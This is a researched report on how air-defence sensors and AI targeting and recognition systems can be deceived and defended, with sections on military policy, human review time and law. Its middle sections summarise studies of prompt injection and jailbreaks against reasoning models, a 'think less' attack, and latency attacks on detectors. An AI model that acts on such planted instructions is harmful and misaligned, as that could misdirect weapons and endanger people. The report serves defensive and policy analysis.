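Suppose three sensors report that an object is 10, 10 and 14 km away, and at most one of them is compromised. The true distance must be 10 km, because if it were 14, two sensors would be wrong. With only two sensors, reporting 10 and 14 km, the crew would know that one reading was wrong but not which. If two of the three sensors are compromised, the attacker can make both report 14 km, and a majority vote will select the false distance.

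In general, if s sensors are compromised, the defender needs at least 2s + 1 sensors in total. With only 2s, half could report one distance and half another, and either half might be false. One more honest sensor gives the true distance a majority. This matches the earlier result that each compromised sensor cancels out an honest one. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) gives the same condition for systems that change over time.

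Detecting an attack takes fewer sensors than working out what is really happening despite it. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) explains the difference in terms of how many sensors a system could lose and still work out what is happening. If any one sensor is enough for that, s + 1 sensors can reveal a significant attack on up to s of them, because readings from at least one unaffected sensor will conflict with the false ones. A fast defence could pause a shot when readings conflict and gather more evidence. However, as in nuclear warning, an attacker could then delay the response to a real missile by interfering with only one sensor.

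The count can also mislead. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of them compromised, which seems to satisfy the rule. The first sensor would give the same reading in either of two situations. Sensors 2 and 3 indicate one situation, and sensors 4 and 5 indicate the other. Either pair could be the compromised one, and the first sensor's reading can't show which. The rule therefore works only if it counts sensors that can distinguish the possibilities in question. For example, a radar that measures only position should not be counted when deciding whether an object is a bomber or a decoy.

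Voting can require a lot of calculation, because the simplest method tests every set of sensors that might be uncompromised. For five sensors with two compromised, there are ten such sets, but for 21 with ten compromised, there are 352,716. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019), in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, call the problem "intrinsically combinatorial" and use a logic-solving program to make the search more manageable. An air defence with a handful of sensors can compare their readings almost instantly, so its main delay comes from pointing another sensor at the object or contacting another unit.

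Counting sensors is misleading when several share a data link, because an attacker who controls the link can falsify the data from all of them. If three of five radars report to a command post through one link and two through another, an attacker needs to break into only the first link to control a majority of the reports. The defender should therefore count the things an attacker would have to compromise separately, including links and software.

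Machine-learning models that vote on an image have a similar weakness if they have learned from similar data. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes images that researchers altered to deceive Google's chatbot Bard. The same images deceived OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time. Suppose an altered image has a 10% chance of deceiving each of three models. If their errors are independent, it deceives a majority only 2.8% of the time. If the same images deceive all three, the figure stays at 10%, and voting adds computing time without protection. RAND's reassuring view of attacks on machine recognition relies partly on the use of several kinds of sensor, which is safer than using several models to examine the same picture.

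### Running a model thousands of times

An adversarial example often works only if the attacker's changes reach the model intact. A method called randomized smoothing disturbs them by adding random noise to the image. The computer makes many noisy copies, runs the model on each and accepts the most common answer. If the answer is stable enough, the method also guarantees that no change below a certain size could have altered it. That size is

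R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16.

R limits the combined size of all the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values. A total change of 1.16, spread evenly, alters each value by only 0.3% of the range from black to white. Changing every value in a 10-by-10-pixel square by half that range gives a total of 8.7, so this guarantee does not cover even a small printed patch.

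Estimating p reliably takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 123.5 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, using photographs from the standard ImageNet collection. *RRISE* (2026) cites about 110 seconds for the original version of the method on an older graphics card and describes such methods as hard to use when time is short. Phalanx has about five seconds to stop a missile once it is in range.

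Lin and colleagues run the model once, estimate mathematically how noise would change its output, and draw random samples from that estimate. This took 10.8 seconds per image and raised the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer from 45.4% to 58.2% for changes of up to 0.5. On a small onboard computer, with images only 32 pixels wide, their method cut the time from 91.8 seconds to 2.8. The guarantee now depends on how well the estimate matches the real model. Also, 10.8 seconds is still longer than the shortest decision time the captain of USS Mason described.

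Some of the work can be done before a weapon is in use. One method that Lin and colleagues compared with their own takes 6.2 seconds per image because a second model predicts the results of the noisy runs. Preparing the training data for that second model takes 180 to 190 hours, and its predictions carry no formal guarantee. Using 100 processors could in principle reduce 123.5 seconds to 1.2, but a missile has little room for them. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, recommends comparing such methods by computing time, memory and how much of the work can run in parallel.

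Methods without a guarantee can be much faster. *TAME* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts an image-recognition model's prompts (learned visual inputs, sometimes combined with text ones) to suit each new image. One round of adjustment adds 0.105 to 0.172 seconds, and it raised average accuracy on altered images by 15 to 26 percentage points. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) describes a method that compares many varied views of the same image. Using 16 views instead of 64 cut the time by more than four-fifths with little effect on accuracy, but the method classified only about 40% of altered images correctly. Letting a weapon fire on such an answer would be risky, though a sudden disagreement between views could be a useful warning.

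### Does more time to reason help?

Language models can also spend longer on a decision by writing out more reasoning before they answer. This matters more for software that reads reports and proposes targets than for a radar or a close-in gun. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against misleading text. In many tests, the success rate of attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Instructions hidden in web pages, for example, stopped working in most settings.

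They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its safety rules. The testers needed 11.0 attempts on average to succeed at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little, at 15.6 to 16.8. Longer reasoning did not help where the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find wordings that the rules did not clearly forbid. In a few tests, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions.

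Altered images were harder for models to resist. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that maximum reasoning reduced the success rate of such images against OpenAI's o1-v only from 46% to 39%. They then compared three related models on 200 altered images, first with an immediate answer and then with up to 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. Developers had hardened two of the models by including altered images in their training.

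| Model | Correct with an immediate answer | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | 38% | 44.5% |
| Lightly hardened | 56% | 65.5% |
| Heavily hardened | 62% | 73% |

Only the two hardened models' gains were statistically significant. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, a much larger model without hardening, improved only from 27% to 27.5% on a harder version of the task. McDonald and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning helps when training has already taught the model to make sense of altered data.

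Hardening also saves time at the moment of decision because it does not require the model to reason for longer. Heavy hardening raised the accuracy of immediate answers on altered images by 24 points, and reasoning then added another 11. But heavy hardening also lowered the accuracy of immediate answers on unaltered images from 69.5% to 62%. A developer has to decide before deployment how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up for resistance to deliberate deception.

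In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed that longer reasoning helps smaller, openly available models resist text attacks. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. At 100 tokens a second, the reasoning would take 160 seconds instead of one.

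The effect reversed when an attacker could see the reasoning. As R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning grew longer, the share of cases in which it contained nothing the attacker wanted fell from about 90% to below 20%. Each extra token is another chance to write something harmful. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 per token, the chance of at least one harmful token is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. Hiding the reasoning does not fully solve the problem if the model can use other software while it reasons. A military assistant that could redirect a drone before finishing its answer might act on a planted instruction that it would have rejected in its final answer.

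An attacker can also try to shorten the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues call this a "think less" attack and found that o1-mini was more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A defender can watch for unusually short reasoning. All these experiments used older models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### Overloading the checks

An attacker can also try to make a check too slow. Many image detectors mark many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compare the boxes and discard duplicates. Comparing n boxes can take up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so an image that produces many false boxes creates a lot of extra work. Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, designed a pattern that does this while leaving the detections of real objects intact, which makes the attack harder to notice. *Overload* (2023) reports that altered images took about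 ten times as long to process on a small onboard computer.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys latency attacks and reports that a large increase in work may cause only a modest delay. One attack raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, and the number of comparisons from about 5,000 to as many as 180 million, but the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. The detector also missed 82% of the objects it had previously found, so the attack would have been hard to overlook.

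Tracking software is more vulnerable because false tracks remain in memory from one picture to the next. An attack called SlowTrack made a complete camera system 28.4 times slower on average. In a driving simulator, it caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. In a separate measurement, it increased the average number of tracks from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. Another attack sent false data to a vehicle that shared sensor data with others. Each update then took more than three seconds, over 90 times longer than normal. Air-defence units that share tracks may be similarly vulnerable, although nobody appears to have demonstrated this publicly.

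An independent study described by Gu and colleagues gives good reason to doubt some of these results. It covered four attacks on duplicate removal, 15 detection models and seven types of hardware. The attacks did not carry over to other versions or sizes of a model. According to the study's calculations, the attacks also could not produce enough boxes to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a graphics processor removed the duplicates. The study did not test attacks on tracking.

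*Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents what it describes as the first defence for object detectors against attacks that slow them down. A simpler precaution is to limit how much the system processes. Gu and colleagues stress that the limit has to apply before the slow step, because a detector that reports at most 300 objects may still have compared thousands of boxes to choose them. The SlowTrack attack remained effective even with a limit of 500 detections per picture, because tracks accumulated from one picture to the next.

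Any such limit creates a new risk. If a computer examines only the 100 most convincing objects, an attacker who creates 100 convincing fakes can keep it from examining a real missile. Giving priority to the objects that would arrive soonest reduces this risk, but the attacker can then make the fakes appear close.

Human checks are easier to overload than automated ones. If a crew needs 15 seconds to ask another ship about each doubtful track, eight false tracks take up two minutes, which is the most warning the crew of USS Mason had of a ballistic missile. An attacker who creates more tracks than the crew can check can cause a mistaken shot if the system fires when time runs out, or protect a real missile if it holds fire.

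Doing the fastest checks first reduces the total delay. Suppose 100 tracks appear at once and the slow check takes 2.8 seconds per track. Checking them all would take 280 seconds. If coded replies and movement tests eliminate 90 tracks in the first two seconds, the slow check needs only another 28 seconds for the remaining ten. Decoys that fly like real weapons would be among those ten, and only a sensor that detects some other difference could eliminate them.

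| Check | Added time | What the defender has to trust | Cases in which it might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded reply (IFF) | Milliseconds, if the aircraft answers | Keys, clocks and working equipment at both ends | Gettysburg, with working equipment; Kuwait, if the F-15Es were answering |
| Random pauses | Milliseconds in tests on wheel sensors | The model of the sensor, and that the object is not a decoy | False tracks over Iraq, if they came from a second radar |
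| Possible movement | Usually one or a few more readings | That the false data does not imitate real movement | Karbala and Gettysburg; the Tornado, if the crew had waited |
| Agreement between sensors | Almost none if all are already observing; otherwise seconds to minutes | That most sensors are honest and do not depend on one link | The Tornado; the Bekaa Valley, if there had been time; it did help in the nuclear false alarms |
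| Repeated runs of a model | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a light version; 2.8 to 123.5 seconds with a guarantee | That the attack resembles those the designers expected | Laboratory tests with altered images; no known weapon incident |
| Longer reasoning by a language model | Seconds to minutes | Hardened training and hidden reasoning | None of the shootdowns; possibly software that proposes targets |

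## Rules on when a weapon may act without a person

American policy allows some weapons to select targets and fire without a person approving each shot. Developers must test these weapons against an opponent who is trying to mislead them, but no rule sets a minimum time for a human decision. Some advocates want Congress to set one. UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 without a commitment to negotiate binding limits.

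### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that a person can stop, so it covers Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" before "operator". This changed little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

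US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

The directive requires tests to give enough confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". An adaptive adversary changes its methods, so trials against one fixed set of decoys would be weak evidence. Weapons that use AI must also withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and their developers must show that they can reprogram them quickly, which would help after a new decoy succeeded. But the directive sets no pass mark, such as a maximum share of decoys that a weapon may fire at.

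The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. Developers must reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which the directive says does not mean removing all risk by never firing. In practice, whoever decides what is acceptable also decides how much speed to give up for robustness. To limit the consequences of a failure, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. It must also show operators its status clearly. The watch team on USS Gettysburg reportedly did not know that IFF was malfunctioning, which a clear status display should reveal.

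Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Weapons that defend crewed vehicles or staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and they target equipment. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, even when the attack is not urgent. All of these weapons must still pass the directive's tests. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but that power does not extend to the directive's separate section on testing.

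The review happens long before a battle and does not delay a weapon's firing, so the need for fast reactions does not by itself justify this exemption. A better justification is that shooting at missiles under supervision is a narrow task. But the exemption depends on what a weapon is intended to attack, and a false reading can make it attack something else, as happened with the Patriot system in 2003.

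### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before this. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated version appears to be public. A yearly review would suit a contest in which decoys change within months, but it could loosen the rules as easily as tighten them.

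NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some Democrats in Congress feared the administration wanted to weaken safety procedures and human input. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

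The definitions matter for deception because the directive applies only to weapons. A program that only proposes targets may therefore be exempt from the directive's tests, even though it could pass a false target to a weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole chain from sensor to weapon as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions.

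### Speed against a five-second pause

Supporters of faster automation argue that the side that observes, decides and acts first gains an advantage that better but later judgement cannot overcome. A crew approving shots one at a time may still be dealing with the third drone when the tenth arrives. Jamming strengthens their case, because a weapon that cannot contact its operator must act alone or do nothing. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has called for the armed forces to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

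Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepts many of these benefits but argues that a person who has no time to judge is only "witnessing an automated decision". In April 2026 it proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that must act without delay.

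The table compares a five-second pause with the times given earlier in this report.

| Situation | Time available | Share taken by a five-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a subsonic missile one mile away | About 5 seconds | All of it |
| The captain of USS Mason deciding how to respond | 9 to 15 seconds | 33% to 56% |
| A ship that detects a supersonic sea-skimming missile | 20 to 40 seconds | 13% to 25% |
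| Patriot's warning of a ballistic missile in Iraq | 30 to 45 seconds | 11% to 17% |
| A drone flying from the Russian border to Rēzekne | About 17 minutes | 0.5% |

The exclusion is therefore necessary, but it exempts many of the weapons most likely to fire before anyone notices a deception. The rule would mainly affect attacking weapons, for which the delay usually does little harm. In five seconds, a drone circling at 50 metres per second flies only 250 metres, and a parked target vehicle will probably not have moved.

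Americans for Responsible Innovation sets a five-second minimum, but undermines it by arguing that there is no meaningful difference between automatic and manual operation when a crew has ten seconds or less. Its defence is that five seconds is necessary for judgement but does not guarantee it.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Part of the evidence for five seconds comes from a study of drivers. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the cars. Longer scenes stopped improving their accuracy on positions at 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20, so five seconds is too short on either measure. The Patriot crew near Karbala in 2003, however,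 could have read the track's speed as a number, which is quicker than estimating it by eye.

More time helps people reject bad advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues had people predict students' performance with help from an AI model. When the model was wrong, participants disagreed with it more often if they had 25 seconds than if they had 10. With 10 seconds, they tended to stay close to the model's answer.

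A person with accurate evidence on the screen can still fail to catch a computer's mistake. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students using it missed about 41% of the problems, while those without a computer missed 3%. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

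For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. This supports giving operators training as well as time to decide. None of these experiments tested trained air-defence crews under attack, who know their equipment better but face far more stress.

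A review that catches only some errors can still be worth the delay. Suppose, as an invented example, that five of every 100 planned shots are at false targets. A pause lets a person catch two of them, but it also lets one real missile through. If a wrong shot is five times as bad as a missed missile, the pause prevents ten units of harm and causes one. If a missed missile is 100 times as bad as a wrong shot, as Bertuccelli's figures for Patriot imply, the pause prevents two units and causes 100. One minimum review time therefore cannot suit every weapon.

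### Testing before purchase

Testing a weapon before it enters service takes no time from the crew that later uses it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants developers to certify AI systems before winning a contract. Each system would come with a document listing gaps in its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses. The group cites Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, which had been trained mainly on Middle Eastern scenes and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added local satellite images.

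In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), defence analyst Branko Ruzic proposes a stricter test for coalition forces' targeting systems. Before purchase, a system would have to cope with spoofing, missing data, lost communications and the equipment of every ally, including captured vehicles. A team playing the enemy could block a system that failed, whereas at present a programme manager can accept the risk and continue. In his hypothetical example, a model labels an ally's Soviet-built T-72 tank as hostile with 89% confidence because every T-72 in its training data was in enemy hands. He also wants commanders to have authority, agreed in advance, to switch off a system that behaves erratically.

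Ruzic answers the objection that testing would slow armies down by arguing that tests take weeks, while a fratricide causes months of disruption. This argument is persuasive for a system bought in peacetime but weaker in a war like Ukraine's, where a defence that arrives two months late may leave a city exposed to thousands of drones.

Testing also has a statistical limit. If a system passes n independent trials without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. Demonstrating the rate calculated earlier for Patriot in Iraq, one mistaken shootdown in about 450,000 friendly flights, would take about 1.35 million flights without an error, which is practical only in simulation. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble what the weapon will meet, but an opponent will look for a deception that the testers left out.

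### What happened when markets stopped

Stock exchanges, where trading programs also react faster than people can check, have tried enforced pauses for decades. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points during the day and recovered most of the loss in minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by American regulators, traced the crash to a fund's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program matched its selling to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs rapidly traded contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster.

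At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in that contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. The pause worked in that market, but many individual shares kept falling elsewhere. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, later admitted using large orders he meant to cancel, a practice traders also call spoofing. American authorities said his orders contributed to the crash, though economists dispute by how much.

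On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The Dow fell about 1% in a few minutes, and many observers blamed programs that trade on news. The fall was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, which required a 7% drop. Prices recovered after the news agency and the White House denied the report. An independent source exposed the deception within minutes, but a missile launched in response to the first message would already have struck.

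Studies of trading halts give mixed results. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), by Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin, compared halts in individual shares with similar periods when trading continued. Volatility on the next full trading day was 50% to 115% higher after a halt. Exchanges usually stop trading for a reason, so the comparison may not remove every difference, but it does not support the idea that a pause reliably calms a market.

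The prospect of a halt can also change how people behave beforehand. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Hui Chen and colleagues show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) how such a rule can make prices more volatile as they near the level that triggers a halt, because traders want to sell before they lose the chance.

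A financial exchange can halt all trading at once because every order passes through its computers, but no one has that power over both sides in a battle. The enemy has no reason to wait if a ship pauses its response, and in five seconds a missile flying at 300 metres per second comes 1.5 km closer. An enemy who knew what triggered the pause could also send false tracks to cause one just before a real attack. A shared pause is possible only when both sides would rather not fight, as two governments might during a nuclear false alarm.

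Limits that one side places on its own machines are easier to copy than limits that need a rival's cooperation. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A limit on the firm's own orders could have contained the loss. A missile battery could likewise leave automatic mode after firing four missiles at targets that no independent sensor had confirmed. With that rule, the Syrian crews in the Bekaa Valley would have had missiles left for the real attack. An enemy could exploit the limit by sending four decoys first, but the battery could still fire with a person's approval.

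### Limits on target, place and duration

In its *ICRC Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people. It would require human supervision of all others and limit their types of target and the area, duration and scale of their use. They should attack only objects that are military by nature and operate only where there are no civilians. In the ICRC's view, people keep control partly by setting these conditions beforehand, so the limits need not slow a shot at an incoming missile.

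Limiting the time a weapon spends in automatic mode reduces the chance of an accident. If 50 friendly aircraft an hour pass a battery that misidentifies one in 10,000, the chance of at least one error is about 11% over 24 hours in automatic mode, but only 0.5% over one hour. The limit protects less well against deception, because an opponent can wait for that hour to send false data.

Some limits also withstand false data better than others. A weapon allowed to fire only at missiles relies on its sensors to recognise them, so a good decoy gets past the restriction. If a drone restricted to one area relies on satellite navigation, spoofing could carry it outside that area while its computer shows it inside. A time limit run by the weapon's own clock is harder to manipulate. Preventing a gun from pointing in certain directions, which could have protected USS Missouri, does not depend on recognising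 the target.

### The Geneva talks

These ideas have not become treaty rules. Countries are discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations at the review conference in November. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

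The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still said countries would negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but ABC News also reports that the outcome contains no commitment to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called it a "significant achievement", and the agreement keeps Russia and the United States in the talks.

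### Who is responsible when a weapon is deceived

Existing law applies to deceived weapons. The main treaty text on deception, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, distinguishes ruses from perfidy. Ruses are lawful tricks, and the protocol's examples include camouflage, decoys and misinformation. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection, for example by pretending to surrender. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but American military law makes a similar distinction.

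The Israeli decoys over the Bekaa Valley and Russia's Gerberas are lawful ruses in themselves. A false IFF reply is generally lawful too, because it imitates a military aircraft, which has no special protection from attack. An attacker who made a drone broadcast an airliner's code to get past a defence would be feigning civilian status, and would probably commit perfidy if the drone then killed soldiers. This should hold even if the code deceived a computer first, since the attacker is exploiting a legal duty that binds the people who use the computer.

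Making an innocent aircraft look hostile is not perfidy as the protocol defines it, because it removes the appearance of protection instead of faking it. But someone who deliberately tricks an air defence into shooting down an airliner is using the defender's missile to attack civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers crimes committed through another person, even if that person is innocent. Proving intent could be difficult, as the dispute over stray drones in the Baltic shows.

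The deceived side still has duties. The protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander with ten seconds can do little to verify a target, but courts could also examine earlier decisions, such as leaving a weapon in automatic mode after repeated IFF failures. The Department of Defense also requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

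An honest mistake usually rules out a war-crimes conviction, because such crimes generally require intent or knowledge. A military can still discipline a careless officer under its own law, which also covers most cases of fratricide. The state may be responsible for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

Weapons manufacturers have often escaped liability in American courts. After USS Vincennes accidentally shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some victims sued the United States and companies that had made the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims because the deaths had resulted from combat. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. A developer whose weapon failed to recognise a decoy could rely on *Koohi*, so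 purchasing contracts may give developers a stronger reason to test for spoofing than lawsuits do.
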